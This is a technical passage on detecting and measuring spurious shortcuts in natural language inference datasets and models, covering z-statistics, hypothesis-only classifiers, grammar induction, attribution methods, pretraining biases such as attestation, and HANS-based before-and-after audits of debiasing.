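Contradictions account for 2,368 of the 2,381 occurrences of "nobody" in SNLI, a share of 0.9945, so

$$z = \frac{0.9945 - 0.3333}{\sqrt{0.3333 \times 0.6667/2381}} = \frac{0.6612}{0.00966} \approx 68.4.$$

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) report the same value in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. The measures rank candidates differently, as two invented words show.

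| Word | Occurrences | Share with contradiction (%) | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 2,381 | 99.5 | 1.09 | 68.4 |
| Invented rare word | 1 | 100 | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| Invented common word | 20,000 | 40 | 0.18 | 20.0 |

Testing 28,000 words will produce some high values by chance, so Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. A word that occurs 20 times exceeds it only if at least 86% of those occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 20,000 times needs only 35%. The top two words for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which a PMI ranking would miss. With such function words removed, Serrano and colleagues' list for contradiction begins with "sleeping", "nobody" and "cat".

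The z-statistic measures how certain a correlation is, so even a weak correlation gets a high z in a large enough dataset. Gardner and colleagues model annotators' habits as the rejection of some examples. Suppose a task has two labels, and annotators discard a fraction $r$ of the examples that pair a certain word with the first label. The second label then accounts for $1/(2-r)$ of the word's remaining occurrences, up from one half. For $r = 0.2$ this is 55.6%, which gives a z of 1.1 with 100 occurrences and 11.1 with 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way never removes the cue, and it pushes more words over the threshold. For the same reason, z-statistics from datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

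The formula works for any feature an auditor can define. Wu and colleagues applied it to length, overlap and the output of a hypothesis-only classifier. In SNLI, the feature "more than 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise" has a z of 123 for entailment. The hypothesis-only classifier's predictions have z values between 422 and 436, far higher than any single word's, presumably because the classifier combines many cues.

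Cues differ between datasets, so they need to be counted separately for each one. According to *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019), the most telling pair of adjacent words in SNLI is "nobody is", which favours contradiction by 222 to 1, while the most telling pair in MNLI, "and never", has a ratio of only 8 to 1. Data written by language models have other cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in NLI training data generated by GPT-4, and "sitting on a bench" equally often in data from Mistral. Debiasing a classifier with generated examples may therefore introduce phrases like these as new shortcuts.

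Counting requires only labelled data, but it can't find a feature that nobody has defined, and it doesn't test the model itself. For example, workers often contradicted a caption about an active person by writing that the person was asleep. A model that compares the two sentences properly will therefore answer "contradiction" for most hypotheses containing "sleeping". The correlation alone can't distinguish this model from one that has only learned to associate the word with that label.

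### Retraining partial-input models

A classifier trained only on hypotheses can learn cues that nobody has defined. If debiasing changed the training data, an auditor can train a new hypothesis-only classifier on the changed data and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. The original bias model doesn't work for this test because it learned the cues in the original data.

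Wu and colleagues debiased SNLI by generating new pairs with the language model GPT-2 and discarding those with features that had high z-statistics for their label. In one version of their dataset, the highest z-statistic fell from over 400 to about 17. Saxon and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on debiased SNLI data from this project, and it still reached 65.3%, compared with 71.6% on the original. They suggest that the generation process introduced new cues. However, their dataset has 1.14 million pairs, which matches a version that keeps every original SNLI pair, whereas the version with the low z-statistics has 0.93 million. Cues in the original pairs may therefore explain much of the 65.3%.

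Debiasing that changes only the loss leaves the data unchanged, so retraining the same kind of classifier on the data would reveal nothing new. The auditor can instead restrict the input in a different way, by showing only the premise, shuffling the words or masking one class of words. High accuracy then suggests that the remaining input contains a cue, but it doesn't identify the cue.

The cue can lie in a hypothesis's content rather than in particular words. Saxon and colleagues trained a multilingual hypothesis-only classifier on MNLI's English data and tested it on XNLI, a set of human translations into 14 other languages. It scored 55.0%, compared with about 60% for a classifier tested on English MNLI. Most of what the classifier had learned still worked after translation, so that part must have concerned the content of the hypotheses, which a list of English words cannot fully capture.

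To locate such cues, Saxon and colleagues devised PECO (Progressive Evaluation of Cluster Outliers). They feed only the hypotheses to a model trained on sentence pairs, take its final internal representations, reduce them to 30 dimensions and sort them into 50 clusters. If the hypotheses contain no cue, every cluster should have roughly the same mix of labels as the dataset. For cluster $i$ and label $j$, the deviation is

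$$s_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(P(j) - P(j\mid i)\bigr)^2.$$

The PECO score counts the clusters whose deviation exceeds a threshold and adds up these counts as the threshold rises from the smallest deviation to the largest. An auditor can read the hypotheses in the clusters with the largest deviations and try to name what they have in common. The clusters come from the model's representations, but they show only how the model groups hypotheses, and its answers may depend on something else.

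The overall PECO score is less useful than the clusters. SNLI scores 0.400 and the debiased SNLI only 0.059, yet a hypothesis-only classifier still reaches 65.3% accuracy on the debiased version, so a low score is not a reason to shorten the list of shortcuts. The score errs in the other direction on CAugNLI, a set of pairs that people edited to change the label. Its hypotheses score 0.351, but a hypothesis-only classifier beats the most common label by just five points. Saxon and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between PECO and the share of normal accuracy that a partial-input classifier recovers, but elsewhere in the paper they give the correlation as 35.8, presumably a percentage.

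### Patterns across both sentences

Hypothesis-only methods miss cues that depend on comparing the hypothesis with the premise. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) examined one such cue, opposite words such as "more" in one sentence and "less" in the other. In SNLI, 61.2% of pairs with such words are contradictions. Counting single words would not reveal this, because each word might be equally common with every label.

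Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, search for such patterns without specifying them first. They fit a probabilistic grammar, a set of rewriting rules with probabilities, that generates the premise and hypothesis together from one tree. Each leaf pairs a premise word with a hypothesis word. The leaf "man/woman" means that the hypothesis replaces "man" with "woman", and a leaf with nothing on the premise side and "tall" on the hypothesis side means that the hypothesis adds "tall". They train the grammar on the sentences without their labels.

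Friedman and colleagues then find the most likely tree for each training pair and rank the subtrees by mutual information with the label. If $Z$ is 1 when the subtree occurs and 0 otherwise, this is

$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z,\,y} p(y,z)\,\ln\frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}.$$

Unlike PMI, mutual information averages over all examples, so a pattern must be both common and informative to rank highly. The highest-ranked patterns on about 65,000 SNLI training pairs included the following.

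| Pattern | Example (premise/hypothesis) | Training pairs | Most common label | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite subject | man/woman | 1,235 | Contradiction | 91.1 |
| Opposite verb | standing/sitting | 695 | Contradiction | 92.6 |
| Added adjective | –/tall | 1,945 | Neutral | 72.1 |
| Copied verb | walking/walking | 1,326 | Entailment | 68.4 |

Among validation pairs with an opposite verb, BERT was right on 99.4% of those with the usual label and 55.6% of those with another label. The second figure is uncertain because the validation set should contain only about 13 such pairs, given that the training set is four times as large and contains about 51.

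An experiment with edited sentences gives stronger evidence and shows why debiased models need a broad list. In one example, the premise is "Two black dogs splash around on the beach" and the edited hypothesis is "The dogs are playing with a white ball". The correct label is neutral because the colours describe different things. BERT answered "contradiction" to at least one such edit in 71.1% of the cases. Just Train Twice lowered this only to 69.7%, and He and colleagues' version of product of experts lowered it to 68.7%, although its bias model had access to the grammar's rules. The same version reduced errors caused by added adjectives from 45.6% to 29.4%. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the antonym shortcut persists because the training data contain few counterexamples.

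The grammar works only for sentence pairs simple enough that a single tree can describe both. Parsing time grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths makes parsing take 64 times as long. Friedman and colleagues had to leave out the longest fifth of SNLI and did not try MNLI, whose sentences are more varied.

### Searching the trained model

Data-side methods produce the same list for every model trained on the same data. To find out which words affect a particular model, Gardner and colleagues gave it single-word inputs, with the word in either the premise or the hypothesis and the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics with the 50 lowest. After training on SNLI, ALBERT, a pretrained model similar to BERT, gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words.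 For RoBERTa, trained on the much smaller dataset RTE, the difference was only 2.2 points. An auditor can use single-word inputs to rank words for the ordinary and the debiased model, then look for words that have a larger effect on the debiased one. However, these inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently in full sentences.

A universal trigger is a word or short phrase that makes a model give a chosen label when added to almost any input. The search method of Wallace and colleagues (2019) starts with a placeholder, uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement would raise the label's probability most over a batch of examples, and repeats this step until the trigger stops improving. The method requires access to the model's parameters. It finds only fixed strings, so it cannot capture shortcuts based on overlap between the premise and hypothesis or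 on a comparison of two words. Adding a trigger can also change the correct label. For example, adding "nobody" to a hypothesis usually changes its meaning, so the model may be right to change its prediction.

Attribution methods score each word's importance for one prediction. The simplest uses the length of the gradient of the output with respect to the word's embedding. An auditor can average each word's scores over a dataset, rank the words, and compare rankings across datasets. A word that ranks high on SNLI but low on another NLI dataset is a good candidate for a shortcut, although the difference may only reflect different subject matter.

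Influence functions instead identify important training examples, by estimating how the loss on a test example would change if training gave slightly more weight to each one. If a wrong "entailment" answer depends mostly on training pairs with high overlap, a reader may recognise the pattern even though it doesn't depend on any single word. The method requires the training data and considerable computation, and a person still has to work out what the influential examples have in common.

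Another method is to group the debiased model's errors by the model's internal representations of them and look for a feature common to each group. This works only if the shortcut causes enough errors to form a group. In SNLI's training set, 13 hypotheses containing "nobody" have a label other than contradiction. The test set is about one fifty-sixth the size, so it should contain fewer than one such hypothesis on average. The strongest shortcuts therefore cause the fewest errors on in-distribution data.

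### Whether explanations find planted shortcuts

Attribution methods often disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show a film review in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from one method and the lowest from two others. To find out which methods to trust, they planted artificial words in datasets of film reviews and toxic comments and trained BERT on the result. They used three kinds of shortcut: a single word that determines the label, a word that determines it only when a second word is present, and two words whose order determines it.

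Models trained with the planted shortcut scored at least 99.7% on test examples that could be solved only by using it, while models trained without it scored 50%. The shortcut was therefore known to be the right explanation for the first group's predictions. The table gives the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, as a range across three datasets.

| Method, applied to BERT | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
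|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient's components | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from masked words | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, with 3,000 altered inputs | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, and LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple model to the changes in output. Both did worse than plain gradient length on two-word shortcuts. But when Bastings and colleagues applied gradient length to an LSTM, an older type of network, it found only about half of the planted words in these shortcuts. A method that works for one architecture or kind of shortcut may therefore fail for another.

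Bastings and colleagues left out overlap and syntactic cues because scores for individual words represent them poorly. They also built their shortcuts from words absent from the original data and made each shortcut perfectly reliable. NLI shortcuts such as negation are less reliable and use ordinary words, so they may be harder to find.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test, in which the person looking for the shortcut doesn't know what it is. They trained image classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class. They tested attribution methods, influence functions and TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user specifies.

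The attribution methods and TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when the auditor knew what to test for, but they were poor at detecting the blur. When the images to be explained contained no planted signal, none of the methods reliably distinguished a faulty model from a normal one. Influence functions helped only if the auditor already had a suitable image with the signal. The attribution methods also gave false alarms. On hand X-rays, they scored 0.65 to 0.81 for models that used the tag and still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for models that ignored it, where 1 means identical to the ideal explanation of a model that uses the tag.

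Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a model for use. Among those who did not know about possible shortcuts, the median rating for faulty models was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. Among those who did know, only users of TCAV rejected the faulty models, with a median rating of 2.

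*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanation methods in a different way and concludes more optimistically that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Neither study used NLI. Overlap and sentence length probably resemble the blur more than the tag, because they have no single location for an explanation to highlight. Attribution is therefore most useful for adding words to the list, and an explanation that highlights nothing suspicious is no reason to remove a candidate.

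### Shortcuts from pretraining

A model can also pick up shortcuts in pretraining, when it learns from large amounts of general text. Statistics computed on SNLI or MNLI cannot reveal them. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found two such shortcuts in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They prompted these models with four worked examples instead of training them on NLI data.

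The first shortcut is attestation, where a model tends to answer "entailment" if it already treats the hypothesis as true. McKenna and colleagues asked each model separately whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, so that almost no premise still entailed its hypothesis. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when they had judged the hypothesis true. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis, too few to easily explain the difference.

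Names seem to trigger the remembered facts. When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with other common names of the same type, which leaves the correct label unchanged, GPT-3.5 recognised 55.3% of the entailments instead of 92.3%. With rare names, it recognised 66.5%. The next table compares examples where attestation points to the correct label with examples where it points to the wrong one. A random classifier scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

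| Model | Original names, aligned | Original names, conflicting | Placeholders, aligned | Placeholders, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

The effect depends on the dataset. On RTE-1, an older collection of more varied pairs, PaLM's score with the original names was only 3.7 points lower on the conflicting examples.

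The second shortcut is relative frequency. General terms tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore predict "entailment" whenever the hypothesis uses more common wording than the premise. With random premises and placeholders instead of names, the three models wrongly predicted entailment 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the hypothesis was more frequent than the premise. McKenna and colleagues estimated the frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books, a rough substitute for the models' training text.

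Newer models may be less susceptible, but researchers are still studying the mechanism. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formalises a related case, in which a model chooses between two entities or actions. The shortcut is to choose the one with the more frequent association in pretraining, even though the prompt favours the other.

BERT and RoBERTa are pretrained too, so attestation is a plausible shortcut for NLI classifiers fine-tuned from them. McKenna and colleagues speculate that it may even explain part of the accuracy of hypothesis-only models. If so, debiasing with a hypothesis-only bias model might incidentally remove some of the model's reliance on attestation. SNLI is poorly suited to testing for what remains, because its hypotheses mostly describe unnamed people in photographs, and a model has no memorized facts about them.

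### Which correlations belong on the list

Gardner and colleagues would list every informative word as a shortcut. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries information about the label, and argue that complex language understanding tasks should meet this condition. "Amazing" usually accompanies praise in film reviews, but a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word, since it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They accept that a system meant only to classify reviews accurately can make good use of the correlation, but they consider it spurious in a test of understanding.

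Eisenstein (2022) disagrees, arguing, as Friedman and colleagues summarise it, that such correlations arise naturally in most language classification settings and that deciding which ones might be harmful takes knowledge of the domain. In NLI, for example, "there are people outdoors" is true of more scenes than "a tall man is selling ice cream", so words like "people" would appear more often with the entailment label even if annotators had no habits in word choice. Researchers can build a dataset in which each word appears equally often with every label, but natural language need not have this property.

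The disagreement is about what a dataset should look like, and it matters less for judging a model's answers. On either view, a classifier is wrong to reject an entailed hypothesis because it contains "nobody". In practice, the views differ in how long the list of shortcuts is, and too many SNLI words pass the z-test for anyone to examine them all closely. Under Alavi's rule, the strongest shortcuts take priority, so an auditor can begin with those and with any likely to mislead the classifier where it will be used. For a model trained on SNLI or MNLI, the list might start with the following shortcuts.

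| Cue | Label it suggests | Main lead | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | z-statistic | The street is empty. → Nobody is on the street. |
| All hypothesis words in the premise | Entailment | z-statistic, HANS | The dog chased the cat. → The cat chased the dog. |
| Almost no shared words | Non-entailment | Accuracy by overlap level | A toddler naps. → One small child is asleep. |
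| Opposite words | Contradiction | Grammar induction | Two black dogs splash around on the beach. → The dogs are playing with a white ball. |
| Added adjective | Neutral | Grammar induction | A man is asleep. → A sad man is running. |
| Hypothesis known to be true | Entailment | Tests of language models | George Bush resided in Texas. → George Bush is a politician from Texas. |
| More common wording in the hypothesis | Entailment | Tests of language models | The senator filibustered the bill. → The senator wrote the bill. |

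## Measuring reliance on held-out examples

An auditor can take a first measurement of a model's reliance on each candidate shortcut using existing test data. The auditor collects the held-out examples that contain the cue, splits them by whether the label associated with the cue is correct, and compares the model's accuracy on the two groups. Several things other than a shortcut can cause a gap in accuracy, and the gap can also disappear without the model getting better at inference.

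### Splitting the test set

Let $y_s$ be the label that cue $s$ suggests, and let $A_s$ and $C_s$ be the aligned and conflicting examples among those that contain the cue. The accuracy gap is

$$G_s = \text{acc}(A_s) - \text{acc}(C_s).$$

If examples where the cue agrees with the label are as hard as examples where it conflicts, a model that ignores the cue will be about equally accurate on both. For a cue as reliable as the word "nobody", the test set has almost no conflicting examples, so the auditor has to write some or edit existing examples to create them.

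For cues that can't be written as a rule, a bias model can split the test set, as in the study by Gururangan and colleagues. The examples it gets wrong are often called the "hard" set. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, subtract a model's accuracy on the hard set from its accuracy on the whole test set. This difference is smaller than $G_s$ because the whole test set includes the hard examples. It equals $b\,G_s$, where $b$ is the share of the test set that the bias model gets right. Their ordinary BERT scored 90.5% on SNLI and 80.6% on its hard set, a difference of 9.9 points. The classifier that defined this hard set was right on 67% of the examples, so $G_s$, the gap between aligned and conflicting examples, is 9.9/0.67, or about 15 points.

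On MNLI, the same difference was 7.8 points for ordinary BERT and between 3.0 and 6.6 points for three debiased models whose published results Asael and colleagues collected. Their own classifier almost eliminated the difference. It chooses the label that makes the premise most probable given the hypothesis, and it treats all three labels as equally likely beforehand, so the hypothesis alone cannot favour any of them. The BERT version scored 65.9% on SNLI and 66.7% on the hard set, so it had no gap, but ordinary BERT scored about 14 points higher on the same hard examples. Reports of the gap should therefore include both accuracies.

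### Counting the errors that the cue predicts

With three labels, a wrong answer on a conflicting example need not be the one that the cue suggests. A model may call an entailed hypothesis "neutral" because it doesn't know a word, and this has nothing to do with the "not" in the sentence. A more specific measure is how often the model, with answer $\hat y$, gives the cue's label when that label is wrong:

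$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat y = y_s \mid s \text{ present},\; y \neq y_s).$$

The natural comparison is $r_{\text{absent}}$, the same rate among examples without the cue. Suppose a test set has 200 pairs with a negated hypothesis and a label other than contradiction, and the model answers "contradiction" on 40 of them, or 20%. Among 1,000 pairs with a label other than contradiction and no negation in the hypothesis, it gives that answer on 80, or 8%. The difference of 12 points is 5.2 times its standard error of 2.3 points, which is too large to attribute to chance.

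*UNMASK* uses this comparison as a screening step, with a significance threshold of 0.01. All ten of its candidate features passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, but later experiments with edited inputs confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. A high rate is therefore a reason to investigate a cue further, but does not prove that the model uses it. The screening also used training examples, whose labels the model had already seen, so held-out examples are a better choice for an audit.

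### Worst-group accuracy

Another approach is to divide the whole test set into groups by correct label and by the presence of the cue, then report the lowest accuracy in any group. If $a$ is 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{y,\,a}\; P(\hat y = y \mid \text{label } y,\ \text{cue } a).$$

MNLI pairs can be split into six groups by their label and whether they contain a negation word. In the *UNMASK* experiments, the hardest group was neutral pairs with a negation word. Ordinary BERT had a worst-group accuracy of 62.1%, and product of experts raised it to 71.3%.

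Worst-group accuracy guards against a method that improves accuracy on one group by lowering it on another. But it covers only the cues that define the groups, and here negation was also among the features the debiasing targeted, so the improvement is not evidence about other shortcuts. Adding more cues soon becomes impractical because the groups get too small. Ten binary cues and three labels would make 3,072 groups, averaging about three examples each from the MNLI development set.

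### A permutation test over many words

The sets for individual words are often too small to test separately, so Serrano and colleagues pool them. For each word, they find the label it most often accompanies in the training data. They put test examples with the word and that label into a "usual-labels" set, and test examples with the word and any other label into an "unusual-labels" set. The null hypothesis is that the model is equally accurate on both sets, in which case its correct answers should be distributed randomly across the examples.

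Take ten examples, six usual and four unusual, of which the model gets seven right: all six usual ones and one unusual one. There are $\binom{10}{7} = 120$ ways to distribute seven correct answers over ten examples. Only $\binom{6}{6}\binom{4}{1} = 4$ of them put six or more among the usual examples, so the p-value is 4/120, or 0.033. In general, with $n_U$ usual examples, $n_N$ unusual ones, $c$ correct answers in total and $k$ of them on usual examples,

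$$p = \sum_{x \ge k} \frac{\binom{n_U}{x}\binom{n_N}{c-x}}{\binom{n_U+n_N}{c}}.$$

Suppose that after debiasing the model still gets seven examples right, but now five are usual and two are unusual. The number of arrangements at least this lopsided is $36 + 4 = 40$, and the p-value rises to 0.33. This does not show that the shortcut is gone. Accuracy is still 83% on usual examples and 50% on unusual ones, and with ten times as many examples the same percentages would give a p-value below 0.001.

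Serrano and colleagues take the 50 words most strongly associated with each label, leaving out stop words such as "the". This gives roughly 150 words for a three-label dataset, of which 137 occur in the SNLI test set. Pooling the words into one test avoids the false alarms that 137 separate tests would produce, but it also means that an example can belong to both sets. If "nobody" usually accompanies contradiction and "outdoors" usually accompanies entailment, then a contradiction with the hypothesis "Nobody is outdoors" has the usual label for "nobody" and an unusual label for "outdoors". Such examples bring the two accuracies closer together and make the test less sensitive.

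The pooled result also doesn't identify the words responsible. A model might stop using "nobody" and start using "sleeping" without much change in the p-value. To assess particular words, an auditor has to test them separately with a stricter threshold, such as 0.05/137, or about 0.0004.

P-values also vary a good deal between training runs. For QNLI, three ordinary RoBERTa models that differed only in their random seed had p-values of 0.0057, 0.024 and 0.053, so the seed determines whether the result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. For QQP, the p-values of the three models trained on reweighted data ranged from about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-19}$. The gap in accuracy, with its margin of error, is more useful than the p-value for comparing a model before and after debiasing.

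### What an overall HANS score hides

An overall score on a challenge set averages over cases on which a model can perform very differently. The product-of-experts result for BERT in *UNMASK* is a clear example.

| HANS examples | Ordinary (%) | Product of experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-entailment, lexical overlap | 9.5 | 54.3 |
| Non-entailment, constituent | 5.3 | 29.0 |
| Non-entailment, subsequence | 1.4 | 15.3 |
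| All non-entailment | 5.4 | 32.9 |
| Entailment (calculated from the other rows) | 99.4 | 94.8 |
| Overall | 52.4 | 63.8 |

The overall gain of 11 points comes mostly from lexical-overlap cases, where BERT went from almost always wrong to right about half the time. Its accuracy on these cases varied across three runs: 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%. On subsequence cases, it still gave the shortcut's answer about 85% of the time.

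The pattern does not carry over to other versions of the method, so developers cannot assume that two debiased BERT models share the same weak spot. Asael and colleagues reprint earlier results that combine both labels. In those results, product of experts raised accuracy on subsequence cases from 55.5% to 65.3% but lowered it on lexical-overlap cases from 80.7% to 72.9%.

Each heuristic also covers several sentence types. For the constituent heuristic, for example, "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" entails neither "The doctor resigned" nor "The lawyer danced". In the original HANS experiment by McCoy and colleagues, ordinary BERT got 49% of such cases right when the hypothesis was the "if" clause and none right when it was the other clause. An audit should therefore list accuracy for each sentence type and each training run.

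### Answering "non-entailment" more often

A model may improve on the conflicting half of HANS partly by answering "entailment" less often, as in the experiment by Sanh and colleagues. Rajaee and colleagues report results on both halves for two models, so we can estimate the size of this effect.

| Model | Training | Entailment (%) | Non-entailment (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 98.5 | 29.3 | 63.9 |
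| | Product of experts | 71.6 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 98.5 | 48.2 | 73.3 |
| | Product of experts | 79.3 | 71.4 | 77.0 |

For BERT, the gap between the halves fell from 69 points to 9, but overall accuracy rose by only three points. Randomly changing 27% of the ordinary BERT's "entailment" answers to "non-entailment" would lower accuracy on entailments to 71.6%, the same as with product of experts, and raise accuracy on non-entailments to 48.6%. Random switching could therefore account for 19 of the 33 points gained on non-entailments, but not the other 14.

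The same calculation is kinder to the BERT model in *UNMASK*. Its accuracy on entailments fell by less than five points, and random switching at that rate would have raised accuracy on non-entailments only from 5.4% to about 10%, compared with the actual 32.9%. (The paper puts entailment accuracy above 97% for every method but one, which does not fit its own overall scores.)

Random switching is a weak baseline, since a developer could instead switch the answers in which the ordinary model is least confident. It is fairer to lower the ordinary model's score for "entailment" by a constant until it gives that answer as often as the debiased model does, and then compare accuracies. If the model's scores are unavailable, an auditor should at least report accuracy on each half. He et al. use the F1 score for each label (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which also drops if a model gives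 that label indiscriminately.

### When conflicting examples are simply harder

A gap can remain because the conflicting examples are hard for any reader. McCoy and colleagues checked this by giving part of HANS to 95 crowd workers, who averaged 76%. Workers from the same platform had scored 92% on MNLI in another study, so HANS is harder. But the workers were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), whereas the models were almost perfect on entailments and nearly always wrong on non-entailments. General difficulty can't explain that imbalance. Three linguists scored 97%, so the official labels are mostly sound.

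Differences between the heuristics are less certain. McCoy and colleagues warn that their subsequence cases may be inherently harder, and people also misread some sentences of this kind. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some participants in a psychology experiment answered that Jerry had played the violin. The low score of 15.3% for subsequences could reflect a stronger shortcut, harder sentences or both.

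The best control for difficulty is human accuracy on both parts of a split, but collecting it costs money. A cheaper control is to compare the debiased model with the ordinary model on the same examples. This controls for difficulty when measuring a change in the gap, but it doesn't establish how much of the remaining gap is due to the shortcut. For that, the auditor needs either pairs of inputs that differ only in the cue or a model trained on data where the shortcut doesn't help, for example because the cue is equally common with every label.

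### Small groups

The worst group in the MNLI experiment has only 87 examples. The rise from 62.1% to 71.3% is a difference of eight correct answers, from 54 to 62, and sampling error on the second figure alone is about ten points either way. Three methods applied to RoBERTa had the same worst-group accuracy, 77.01%, because each averaged 67 correct answers. The lowest of several noisy figures also tends to understate the true worst-group accuracy.

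Counting the changed answers is more informative than comparing two percentages, because both models label the same examples. If debiasing corrected eight answers and made none wrong, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.008. If it corrected 20 and made 12 wrong, the net gain is still eight, but the p-value is about 0.2. An auditor needs about 900 examples to estimate an accuracy near 70% to within three points, ten times as many as this group has. Combining the matched and mismatched MNLI sets helps a little, but beyond that someone has to collect or write more conflicting examples.

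### Tuning on the challenge set

A challenge set stops being a fair test once developers use it to make choices. The three product-of-experts runs in *UNMASK* have an average lexical-overlap score of 54.3%, but a developer who kept only the best run would report 74.7% for the same method. Choosing a learning rate, a penalty or a stopping point by HANS score has the same effect.

A model trained on examples similar to the test set can score well while still relying on a shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to MNLI, BERT did very well on HANS. They then left some templates out of the added data. BERT still did well on some of the omitted types, but it got none of the entailed passives right, probably because the added data still contained passive premises labeled non-entailment. BERT may have replaced the overlap shortcut with a rule about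 passives, which testing only on the templates used in training would not have revealed.

The remedy is to keep two challenge sets for each shortcut, built from different templates, and to use one to guide choices during development and the other only once, at the end. An outside dataset is better still. McCoy and colleagues used pairs of comparatives such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", a construction absent from HANS. The augmented BERT improved greatly on the short pairs but only modestly on the long ones.

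### Before and after, for every shortcut

Even with these precautions, an auditor who tests only the targeted shortcut will miss a substituted one. Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) included a second test in *Debiasing Masks*. Besides ordinary debiasing, they tried pruning, which here meant learning which of a trained BERT's weights to set to zero and leaving the rest unchanged. They measured accuracy on HANS and on entailed MNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, where negation wrongly suggests contradiction. The figures are averages over five runs.

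| Model | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Entailed pairs with negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.4 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Pruned without debiasing | 83.2 | 64.2 | 77.9 |
| Retrained against a small weak learner | 83.0 | 67.8 | 72.4 |
| Pruned against a small weak learner | 82.2 | 67.9 | 74.0 |
| Pruned against a hypothesis-only model | 82.9 | 64.3 | 79.0 |

Retraining against a weak learner raised the HANS score by six points but lowered accuracy on the negation pairs by six. Testing only on MNLI and HANS would have missed that drop. Pruning without debiasing is a useful control because it accounts for the whole HANS gain of the model in the last row.

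The negation set contains only entailments, so lower accuracy on it does not establish that reliance moved from overlap to negation. A model that answered "entailment" less often after debiasing would gain accuracy on the conflicting half of HANS and lose it on the negation set, even if its handling of "not" had not changed. Meissner and colleagues do not report two figures that would separate these explanations: accuracy on entailed pairs without negation, and the share of wrong answers that are "contradiction" rather than "neutral".

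A full audit table therefore needs results for both parts of every split. The example below uses invented numbers for a model debiased only against word overlap.

| Cue and the label it suggests | Aligned, before → after (%) | Conflicting, before → after (%) | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap, entailment (targeted) | 98 → 90 | 30 → 60 | 68 → 30 |
| Negation, contradiction | 92 → 93 | 78 → 70 | 14 → 23 |
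| Low overlap, non-entailment | 96 → 96 | 58 → 58 | 38 → 38 |
| Added adjective, neutral | 88 → 84 | 75 → 71 | 13 → 13 |

Here the overlap shortcut is weaker but still present, the low-overlap shortcut is unchanged, and the losses on added adjectives look like a general drop in accuracy. The debiased model may have substituted negation for overlap as a shortcut. The negation gap could also have grown because overlap no longer offsets it on some examples, as the additive rule predicts. The auditor can check this by recomputing the gap for both models using only pairs without full overlap. If the gap grows there too, the growth is not explained by full overlap no longer offsetting negation.

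The "before" column must come from a model trained with the same settings as the debiased one. Ordinary BERT gets 29.3% of the HANS non-entailments right in Rajaee and colleagues' experiments but only 5.4% in *UNMASK*, which used larger batches, a lower learning rate and more passes over the data. This 24-point difference between two models without debiasing is nearly as large as the gain *UNMASK* reports for product of experts.

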